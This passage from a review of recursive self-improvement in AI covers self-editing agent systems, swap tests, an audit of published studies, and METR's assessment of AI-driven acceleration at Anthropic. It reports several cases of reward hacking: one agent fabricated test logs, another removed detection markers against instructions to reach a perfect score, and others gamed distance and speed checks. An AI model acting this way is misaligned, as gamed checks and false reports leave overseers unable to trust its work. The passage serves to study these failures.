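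4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to another 140. Every agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from software projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent in a run of about two weeks. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view files by line, replace single passages instead of whole files, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

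The Polyglot result shows how much selection can inflate a score. On the tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, but almost a third of that gain disappeared on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure may be too high for the same reason, since it also comes from tasks that guided the search. Much of the improvement was real, however. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent, without any selection on that benchmark. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

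The researchers also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the original agent wrote every change, so the improver never got better. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version had no archive and always edited the latest working agent, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. The full system scored higher than both. It sometimes needed the archive to recover from a drop in scores, since two of the final winner's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

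The run with the frozen improver is evidence that self-editing helped over the whole search, but it is not a swap test. Zhang and colleagues argue that higher benchmark scores still imply a better improver, since editing one's own code is a coding task and the benchmarks measure coding. This argument is only partly convincing, because someone who can implement any feature on request may still be poor at deciding which features are worth having. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, note that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. One successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the pooled success rate of each candidate and all its descendants.

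Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving, but they expect the fixed model to limit the system. *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents* (Siegel, 2026) describes 105 runs in which one agent edited another. The edits helped where success depended on tools and workflow, but not where it depended on the model's reasoning.

This ceiling depends on the model, however. With the original harness, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, no better than the older model. With the evolved harness, it solved 59.5 percent. A harness that had stopped improving with one model might therefore have room to improve again with the next.

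### Hyperagents, whose improver can edit itself

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that decides what to change next, and the agent could not edit it. In March 2026, some of the same researchers published *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which removes this restriction. The system is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the job that the benchmark scores. The meta agent reads the archive of earlier programs and their results, then rewrites either part, including itself. The language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

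The researchers ran the system five times for 100 rounds on two jobs at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions, which set the goal for a learning program, so that a simulated four-legged robot would learn to walk. In the held-out robot test, the system had to write a reward function for a different goal, getting the robot's body as high as possible.

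Median accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71 percent. The initial zero is misleading, because the original agent gave its answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, and a coin toss would have got half of them right. With the meta agent frozen, the median stayed at zero, so most of those runs never solved the format problem. The robot task gives a fairer comparison, since the original agent sometimes produced a working reward. The score on that task rose from 0.060 to 0.372 with an editable meta agent and to 0.213 with a frozen one. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to these tasks scored 59 percent on the papers and 0.348 on the robot task, and neither difference from the hyperagents was statistically significant.

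The researchers then ran a swap test on a new job, grading solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. They took evolved hyperagents from the earlier runs and separated the two parts. Each improver had 50 rounds to produce a better grader, during which it could not edit itself. The table shows the median gain in accuracy on held-out solutions over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

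| Improver (meta agent) | Starting grader (task agent) | Median gain | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Starting from the same original grader, the evolved improver gained 0.620 and the original improver gained nothing. This is an improver gain in the sense of the first section, and it carried over to a job neither improver had worked on. The evolved meta agents had written themselves a tool for tracking scores across rounds and a memory for storing conclusions. In one stored note, an agent recorded that a certain version was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and recommended combining it with a more balanced one.

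But the original grader again scored zero because of its answer format. The evolved improvers came from runs that had already solved this problem for paper review, so they were likely to fix it early. That fix alone accounts for an unknown part of the 0.620.

A longer experiment suggests that the advantage is mainly a head start. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 200 rounds on the grading job, with improvers that could edit themselves. It reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original one, which is not a significant difference. They think this supports the possibility of compounding, since gains are harder to make near the top of the scale. The evidence for that is thin, because the evolved improvers' lead had almost disappeared instead of growing. They also say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

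An evolved improver also raised the held-out test accuracy of a human-designed grader from 0.670 to 0.700 in 200 rounds. A swap test starting from that grader would be more informative than the one starting from zero, because the grader already worked and a formatting repair could not explain the result.

### AIDE² and its eight-day run

In July 2026, Weco AI announced AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent for AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits code for a task until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, runs the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps it if its average score is the best so far.

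The tasks include training models, solving programming-contest puzzles and improving agent harnesses. The inner agent is given only a public score, while the outer loop selects by a private score on data hidden from the inner agent. The language models stay fixed, with Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash in the inner one.

The main run lasted eight days and had no human help. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the loop accepted seven, the last at step 85. The best private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for Weco's production agent, which its staff had developed over two years.

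The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself. A search that tries 99 useless changes will accept about four of them by luck, as the first section explained, and Weco's two other complete runs accepted two and four. The held-out tests are much more convincing. On four benchmarks not used in selection, the final agent matched or beat the production agent. One of them, improving a weather-forecasting model, resembled none of the selection tasks. The evolved agents found nearly the same large improvement in all three attempts, while the original and production agents found something comparable in at most one.

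Improvements late in the run were less general. The agent from step 47 outperformed the final agent on two of the four benchmarks, including the weather problem.

Many of the changes the loop accepted save money or spread effort more sensibly. The original agent put its full, growing history into every prompt. The final agent reads a short summary instead, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for experiments. It also divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on its best solution.

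Other changes had little effect or are harder to interpret. A penalty for suspiciously high scores never altered which solution the agent chose. The final agent repaired one task's scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the agent's private score without making the agent a better researcher. The repair could not have affected the four outside benchmarks.

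Weco's production agent wrote all 99 rewrites in the main run, so the improver did not change, despite the word "recursive" in the paper's title. Weco therefore ran a separate swap test, which it calls an ignition test. Both sides started with the agent from step 47. That agent also wrote the rewrites on one side, while the production agent wrote them on the other. Each side completed three runs of 50 steps.

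The evolved agent's runs ended at 0.780 on average and the production agent's at 0.782. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and they considered a larger one too expensive. The main run, which had also continued from the agent of step 47, ended at 0.778. These similar scores suggest a shared ceiling, which the tasks or Gemini 3 Flash may have set. If so, the final scores could not have shown which improver was better, and speed would be a fairer measure. The evolved agent's average reached its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent's after about 40. That difference would matter if it held up, but with three runs on each side it could easily be chance.

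Weco also did not try the original agent in the outer loop, so the experiment can't show whether eight days of rewriting had made the agent better at making improvements than it was at the start. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco wrote that it did not think the system was near an intelligence explosion. In a September 2026 survey of the field, Wen likewise concluded that systems had improved how they produce updates in limited settings but had not shown reliable acceleration.

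### Training the model that proposes the changes

The agents described so far rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model itself. *Frontis-MA1* (2026), from the company Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, describes an experiment that changed the model. The researchers assembled 5,758 machine-learning tasks that a computer can score, then trained a 35-billion-parameter model to draft, improve and debug programs, and to combine two programs into one. Programs that scored well when they ran had more influence on the training.

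The trained model outperformed the model it came from when both ran in the same search program with 12 hours of GPU time per task. On a benchmark of past data-science competitions, the original model reached medal level in 39 percent of attempts and the trained one in 61 percent. On a held-out benchmark, the system matched the best known result on 50 percent of tasks with the original model and 70 percent with the trained one.

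Only the model differed, so the experiment comes close to a swap test, and it shows a large gain in skill at improving machine-learning programs. But people designed the training, and the experiment covers only one generation, so it does not test whether the trained model would be better at producing a successor. Training the model is at least an attempt to get past the ceiling that Siegel found for changes to the harness.

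### When the test stops separating good from better

*Who evaluates the evaluator* (Cambridge Machine Learning Systems Lab, 2026) compares a self-improving agent to a student studying for one particular exam. Once the student gets everything right, nothing further counts as improvement.

Selection by test score usually weakens well before agents reach a perfect score. Suppose a test has 50 tasks, and a new agent has half the error rate of the old one. If the old agent solves 40 percent of such tasks on average and the new one 70 percent, the new one will almost certainly score higher. But if the old agent solves 96 percent and the new one 98, there is about a 39 percent chance that the new one won't score higher. At that level, the test would miss many improvements that halve the error rate.

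Researchers can write a harder test, and they regularly do for leading models. But then people are supplying part of the improvement.

Gaming the evaluation also becomes more attractive as real improvements get harder to find. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, from Sakana AI, reports that its coding agent sometimes wrote a fake log of software tests it had never run, then later read the log and treated it as proof that its changes worked. The researchers then asked the system to reduce these fabrications and gave it a score that depended on special markers in the agent's output. Several solutions did reduce them, but in some cases the agent removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and one such version got a perfect score. The researchers noticed this because the archive records every change.

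EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic exploited the same kind of weakness forty years earlier. In both cases, the system could write to the record its score depended on.

Hidden scores seem to reduce reward hacking, in which an agent gets a better score without the intended benefit. Srikanth and colleagues tested AIDE² on writing kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, a task that had played no part in selection. Agents saw how fast a kernel ran by itself, and the researchers then measured how much of the speed-up survived in real training runs. They counted 55 percent of cases as reward hacking for the original agent, 32 percent for the final one, and 39 percent for Weco's production agent. With 38 cases, the final agent had only three fewer cases of reward hacking than the production agent, but nine fewer than the original.

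### The Red Queen method

Iacob and colleagues try to raise the ceiling by letting the evaluator improve too. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The search runs in phases:

1. One evaluator stays fixed for the whole phase and scores every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the search also produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
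3. At the end of the phase, a new evaluator takes over if it does better on those examples than the current one.
4. The program deletes all scores that depended on the old evaluator, and the next phase ranks the agents again.

The second step is the anchor. Without it, agents and evaluators could drift together towards work that satisfies the evaluator and nobody else.

The programming results are the best grounded, because ordinary software tests can also score the agents directly. The evolving evaluator is a code reviewer, which adds information beyond pass or fail. The experiment used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting and compared the method with a similar search whose evaluators never changed. At equal cost the two were about level. After that, the search with fixed evaluators found no better agent, while the Red Queen search kept improving and finished at 82.1 percent of held-out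 tasks against 75.0. The reported percentages fit a test with 112 attempts, so the gap is probably eight attempts, which is encouraging but could be partly luck. On Polyglot, the Red Queen search scored 71.7 percent against 69.9, with less computation.

Both searches let the agents edit their own improvement procedure but used different evaluators, so the comparison does not measure improver gain. The result suggests that a better evaluator can restart progress in a stalled search, whether or not the improver has changed.

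There is no software test for research papers, so only AI reviewers scored them. The table shows the percentage of each system's papers that four AI reviewers accepted.

| AI reviewer | Writer from the search with fixed evaluators | Best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reviewer by Sakana AI | 1 | 5 |
| Reviewer from the original hyperagents | 12 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators | 64 | 86 |
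| Red Queen reviewer | 10 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 40.5 |

The best Red Queen writer took about five times as much computation to find, but another averaged 38.8 percent with nearly equal computation. All four reviewers preferred the Red Queen papers, so the writer had not merely adapted to its own reviewer. These results don't establish whether the papers are good, because no human reviewed them and the acceptance rate for the same set of papers was 5 percent with one reviewer and 86 percent with another.

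For mathematical proofs, whether the best Red Queen prover outscores one designed by people depends on the graders. With a panel of three AI graders, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and the human-designed prover averaged 4.07. Without the Red Queen grader on the panel, the Red Queen prover scored 4.03 and the human-designed prover 4.08. On this reduced panel, the Red Queen prover still beat the one from the search with fixed evaluators, which scored 3.60, but it had used about four times as much computation.

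Human decisions on papers are a firmer check on the reviewers than on the agents that write the papers. A reviewer that predicts decisions on human papers well may still misjudge machine-written ones. The reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human papers. To correct this, the Red Queen search collects AI papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and rewards later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepts about 30 percent of both AI and human papers and still agrees with 80 percent of the human decisions.

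This correction rests on the assumption that the collected papers did not deserve acceptance, which is reasonable while AI papers are mostly weak. If the writers became really good, reviewers would learn from the same rule to reject good work.

The fixed examples may also limit how good an evaluator can get, and Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that they added the collected papers for this reason. Since two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the same submissions, not even a perfect reviewer could predict every decision. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to show how far the method can go. Human grades can anchor an evaluator only as far as the graders can tell good work from better work. Beyond that point, the evidence has to come from tests that don't depend on anyone's judgement,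 such as running the code, verifying a formal proof or doing the experiment.

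## What an audit of published self-improvement studies found

In the first 17 days of October 2026, researchers posted 55 papers that mention recursive self-improvement in the title or abstract. Chen and colleagues, whose five claims and swap test appear in the first section, audited this fast-growing literature to see how often studies have the evidence their claims require. Most studies tested the final system in some way, but few reran the whole process or properly compared an early improver with a late one.

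### How the researchers drew and coded the sample

On 17 October 2026, Chen and colleagues searched arXiv, a public archive of research papers, for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. They found 173 records, most of them from September and October. They kept 114 studies that ran an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. They excluded surveys, position papers and pure theory. They included studies whose loops failed, but researchers may be less likely to write those up. Ninety of the 114 studies call their own system recursively self-improving, and the other 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

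For each study, the researchers recorded 30 items, such as which claims it makes, which tasks guided the search, what graded the final test, and how often the whole loop ran. An AI assistant read every paper and proposed the codes. A human coder who had not seen the assistant's codes then coded 30 randomly chosen studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which codes were the human's. The third reader sided with the human in 174 cases, so the assistant got about one code in five wrong.

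Chen and colleagues corrected the codes for the sampled studies, clarified their coding rules and recoded the rest, again with AI assistance. No human checked most of those codes individually. The comparisons between improvers are more reliable, because a second person coded all of them without seeing the first codes.

### What the studies tested

| Evidence reported | Studies out of 90 | Percent |
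|---|---|---|
| Some test beyond the tasks that guided the search | 81 | 90 |
| A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 | 60 |
| Test results from several rounds or checkpoints | 39 | 43 |
| A comparison with a non-recursive method on the same budget | 33 | 37 |
| Two or more reruns of the whole loop, with test results | 20 | 22 |

The first two rows differ by 27 studies. Fourteen of these also used their test tasks to make some choice, such as which version of the system to report. Five held out only part of the main result, and eight did not explain how the test tasks related to the search.

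The 60 percent is probably too high. Among the 22 self-described recursive studies in the human-coded sample, only 45 percent had a test independent of selection, and 14 percent had tested reruns. With so few studies, the share with independent tests could plausibly lie anywhere between 27 and 65 percent. But AI-assisted coding also recorded independent tests in the remaining studies more often than human coding did. By human coding, 55 percent of the 22 studies presented their work as broader than what they had tested, compared with 30 percent in the full set of 90.

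Of the 90 studies, 66 ran the loop once or did not state how often they ran it. This matters because the results of these loops depend heavily on chance. One study on detecting faked medical images did repeat its runs, and found that the best result from a single run often did not recur with other random seeds. Reruns are probably scarce because of their cost, since one run can involve training models or thousands of agent attempts.

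Because a search for one phrase misses work that does not use it, the researchers applied the same coding to 20 well-known works that Wu and colleagues had selected for their survey, 18 of which were not in the search results. The pattern was similar. Nineteen had at least a partly separate test of the final system, but only five had tested reruns.

### Development scores that outside tests did not confirm

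A robotics study by Jiaming Wang shows how a loop can pass its own tests without achieving its goal. The loop accepted a new skill only after replays, trials in fresh scenes and a test on a held-out task. Over 123 rounds it accepted several changes, but the robot never completed the target task. One check counted the target as reached if the robot came within a certain distance, and the agent learned to stop exactly at that distance.

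The second case concerns RRSI, a method for evolving agent harnesses that includes restraints against overfitting. When its developers removed the restraints, the evolved harness scored 92.8 on the tasks used to evolve it, higher than any other version. But on unfamiliar kinds of tasks it averaged 40.3, within a point of a harness that had not been evolved.

Outside tests can also confirm a gain but show that it is shrinking. In ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, the error on the tasks that provided feedback fell from 39.6 to 21.3 percent over three rounds. The gains on seven outside benchmarks were 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when results on three of the benchmarks got worse.

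Such disagreements may be common. Only 26 of the 90 studies reported development and test results in a form that would show a disagreement, and 22 of those reported one. That 85 percent rate may not hold for all loops, because authors who notice a disagreement have a reason to report both scores. Some of the disagreements also concerned a rejected variant or a rival method.

### Spending the same compute on plain search

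Even a real gain on a proper test may have nothing to do with recursion. A loop that runs for days uses a lot of computation, and a simpler search might have found an equally good system with the same amount. In a budget-matched comparison, researchers give the same resources to a method without the recursive part and attribute only the difference in results to the loop. In 2019, this kind of comparison showed that random search with a fair budget removed most of architecture search's apparent lead.

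The choice of simpler method for comparison matters a great deal. A loop can beat the best of one large batch of variants of the original system just by building on its own results, even if its improver never changes, as the earlier calculation of noisy selection showed. A fixed improver that works step by step and makes the same number of proposals is a much stricter comparison.

*MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a small language model in three ways: it writes training data, edits the harness and retrains the model. The same model also acts as the scheduler, choosing which operation to run next. With this scheduler, the average score on four coding, science and mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points. On the same budget, the same operations raised it by 7.3 points in a fixed order and 4.5 in a random order. About two thirds of the gain therefore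 required no adaptive scheduling.

Researchers also have to say which budget they matched. Two methods can make the same number of proposals but use very different amounts of training time, and neither figure includes human work. In the robotics study, people repaired the harness about twice for every skill the loop accepted.

### The four matched swap tests

Of the 90 studies, 26 claim that their improver got better. Twenty-three of these report a comparison, and the new process did better in 22. Seven of the 23 compared a full run with a frozen improver to one in which the improver could change, and nine compared something else, such as a different method. Three started both improvers from the same point but did not state that the budgets were equal. The remaining four started both from the same point and stated that the budgets were equal. The swap test of AIDE² is not among these four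 because Chen and colleagues did not count the AIDE² paper as claiming a better improver.

The oldest of the four studies, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023), dates from the time of GPT-4. It started with a short program that prompts a language model for several improved versions of some code and returns the best, then used this program to improve its own code. The training task was to predict labels that depend on a hidden subset of ten bits, given examples with some wrong labels.

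Average results on new instances of this task rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One of the better improved programs also beat the original on all five unseen tasks. Its average score was 62 percent, compared with 41 percent for the original, but the gains ranged from 1.5 points on a facility-placement problem to 54 points on a logic problem. The language model itself never changed, so these gains all came from better ways of using it.

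Tan and colleagues ran their swap test after the first round of improvement. They made two copies of the improved system and gave one to the original improver and the other to an improver that had rewritten its own scheduling policy. Both improvers had the same budget. The original improver added 4.9 points on average, and the rewritten one added 7.2.

Tan and colleagues then continued both branches to a fifth round. The branch with the updated improver finished 26.2 points above the starting system, compared with 20.7 for the other. They call this compounding, but the gain per round shrank from 7.2 points to 1.4 with the updated improver and from 4.9 to 0.7 without it. The updated improver's lead per round also fell, from 2.3 points to 0.7. Only the second round is a true swap test, because the two systems differed after that. The later figures therefore cannot establish whether the improver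 itself stopped getting better.

Even the better branch ended at an average of about 66 percent, so the benchmarks still had room for improvement. Tan and colleagues offer another explanation. Their system can rearrange and reinforce what its model already knows, but it cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. On this view, the system can improve only until it makes the best use of its existing knowledge, unless new information comes in from outside, such as from documents or experiments.

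In *Sivia*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the third swap test on a system that draws overview figures for research papers. The system uses a set of drawing instructions and an updater, a second text that tells a language model how to improve those instructions in response to criticism. After two rounds of learning, they applied the original and learned updaters to the same instructions and criticism. On 48 new papers, figures drawn with the learned updater's instructions showed 91.5 percent of the required relationships correctly, compared with 81.6 percent for the original's. The 95 percent interval for the difference is 6.5 to 13.4 percentage points.

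This is a clear improver gain, but people supplied the criticism and decided which updates to keep. The experiment also covers only one learning history and one set of starting instructions. The learned updater came from the same rounds as the criticism, so it might do less well with new criticism.

In the fourth study, *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, training changed the improver's own parameters. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a model plan how several copies of itself should divide up a research task, carry out the plans and judge the results. They then trained the model on its best work. For the swap test, the original model carried out both its own plans and the trained version's. Two stronger outside models preferred the results of the trained version's plans in 64 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

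Eight of the twelve tasks in this test had also supplied training material, which favors the trained version, and one of the two outside judges had written the tasks. On two programming benchmarks that software tests can score, the model got slightly worse over two generations, falling from 62.6 to 61.1 percent on one of them. The second generation beat the first 61 percent of the time, while the first had beaten the original 54 percent of the time. This pattern fits compounding improvement, but it is based on three tasks and the opinions of AI judges.

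A later improver can therefore be better than an earlier one, sometimes by a lot. None of the four studies shows improver gains that grow over a stated number of rounds. Zelikman and colleagues came closest to the right design because they tested each round's improver from the same starting point, but they report only that scores rose. Almost none of the studies tested for compounding, so the lack of evidence for it in those that didn't does not count against it.

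### Fixed evaluators and unpublished work

Mingguang Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Nearly all of the papers study bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator. Few study open-ended self-improvement, which has no fixed outside standard and also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement. The survey sorted papers mainly by keywords in their titles and abstracts, so the split is approximate, but moderate errors would not change this conclusion.

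These definitions leave out an important case between the two, in which a system rewrites its own improver while an outside test stays fixed. Several systems in the previous section work this way. Rewriting the improver can be enough for recursion, and the fixed test keeps the gains measurable, at least until scores are nearly perfect.

The choice of test also determines where researchers build such loops. Tan and colleagues counted 55 of them across 22 fields, and 53 were in fields where people can check success by running code, simulating a design or reproducing a published result. Of the other two, one depended on physical instruments and one on expert judgement. There is therefore little published evidence about self-improvement in work such as history or economics, where answers are much harder to check.

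It also provides little evidence about the companies that build the leading models, which have more computing power than most of the researchers in either survey. Outsiders see only the work these companies choose to publish, and Chen, Wang and Qu point out that this leaves the most advanced part of the field largely out of view. A company could have run repeated swap tests on its own models and found growing or shrinking gains, but neither survey would include the tests if they were unpublished.

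## Measurements inside AI companies

Nobody has a controlled measurement of how much AI speeds up the development of leading models, because no company trains its next model twice, once with AI help and once without. Instead, there are figures that companies publish about themselves and one long inspection by outsiders. Trials of programmers and public records of discoveries provide a partial check.

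### AlphaEvolve at Google

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that searches for better algorithms. A person gives it a starting program and an evaluation function that automatically scores any version of the program. Google's language model Gemini writes variants, the system runs and scores them, and the best ones become starting points for more variants. AmoebaNet came from the same kind of evolutionary search, but with random changes instead of changes written by a language model.

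Google used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still free, and the rule recovers some of this stranded capacity, on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found a faster kernel for multiplying large matrices, an operation that Gemini's training repeats constantly. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes Google's announcement that the kernel became 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

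These two percentages imply that speeding up the kernel could shorten training by at most about 5 percent. A kernel that is 23 percent faster needs 1/1.23, or 81 percent, of its former time, so it saves 19 percent. For that saving to equal 1 percent of the whole training run, the kernel must originally have taken up about 5 percent of the run.

The 1 percent cut in training time lets Google do 1/0.99, or 1.01, times as much training on the same chips. That factor stays at 1.01 unless more savings follow. With a new saving of the same size every year, it reaches 1.05 after five years and 1.11 after ten. METR cites an estimate that the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware fell about 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a 1 percent saving equals four days of progress, and matching the trend would take more than ninety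 such savings a year.

AlphaEvolve sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. But this feedback loop is too weak to compound much. If savings initially came once a year and each one made the next arrive 1 percent sooner, ten years would bring about 10.5 savings instead of 10.

OpenAI has since reported a larger gain. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that predicts the next few tokens for the large one to check. The resulting improvements made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. This lowers the cost of running a model, including one that does research, but it is a single step. Companies rarely disclose how many such steps they make, which one would need to know to judge whether they add up to a faster pace.

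### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

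The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single scale for models, which combines many benchmark scores. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. In one year, Anthropic had made about as much progress as it would have made in two at the earlier pace.

The 95 percent interval for this ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent speed-up only corrects an error, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before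 on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

The ratio doesn't show what caused the faster pace, but METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, while other factors likely contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also arrive at 1.7 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. For the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3, the same calculation gives 1.24 and 2.6.

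Researchers would have to work considerably more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, because they also depend on chips to test their ideas. METR's ratio doesn't show whether the doubled pace could sustain itself with a constant supply of staff and chips.

METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon. For now, the acceleration seems to come from agents that help people with research, while people still make the most important decisions.

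### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to disclose that this had happened.

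The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would have been especially useful because they isolate the effect of better methods, which automated research is supposed to improve. Benchmark scores also reflect the effect of bigger training runs.

Outsiders can therefore check some of METR's conclusions much better than others. The ratio of 1.9 comes from a graph that METR published, and readers have already redrawn it. But METR's reasons for the guess of 80 percent are redacted, as Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.) Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, singles out the finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration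 over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might well have reached a different figure.

METR's access was also limited. It worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. It had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part midway. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

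In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that its research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". This wording obscured how close the estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

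The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reads the November findings as showing that Anthropic has passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

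### Code, research and staff estimates

Anthropic's figures have grown much faster than METR's ratio. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing put the share above 90 percent for September. These figures measure how much of the code Claude wrote, not how much time it saved. If writing code took up a quarter of an engineer's week, an AI that did all of it without taking any of the engineer's time would let the engineer finish a third more work. The share also has little room left to grow, however much the models improve.

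The volume of code has no such limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports 8 times as much code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The filing gives a third-quarter figure of over 45 times the 2024 level. METR estimates that the models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so a large increase in code seems to bring a much smaller increase in progress.

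Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) still thinks the eightfold figure is informative. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, it implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. A simplified model would make a researcher's output proportional to *c*ˢ × *w*¹⁻ˢ, where *c* is the amount of code, *w* is all other work, and *s* is the share of the researcher's time spent coding. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8ˢ, which is 2 if *s* is a third and 2.8 if *s* is a half.

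Kwa also lists reasons the estimate could be too high. AI might use more than twice as much code for the same function. Agents might speed people up more than twentyfold on code that nobody would have written before and that is worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code. Because working this way is fun, researchers might also produce code that adds nothing to their research. In the simplified calculation, if half of the new code is padding, the factor of 8 falls to 4, and a researcher who codes a third of the time gains a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.

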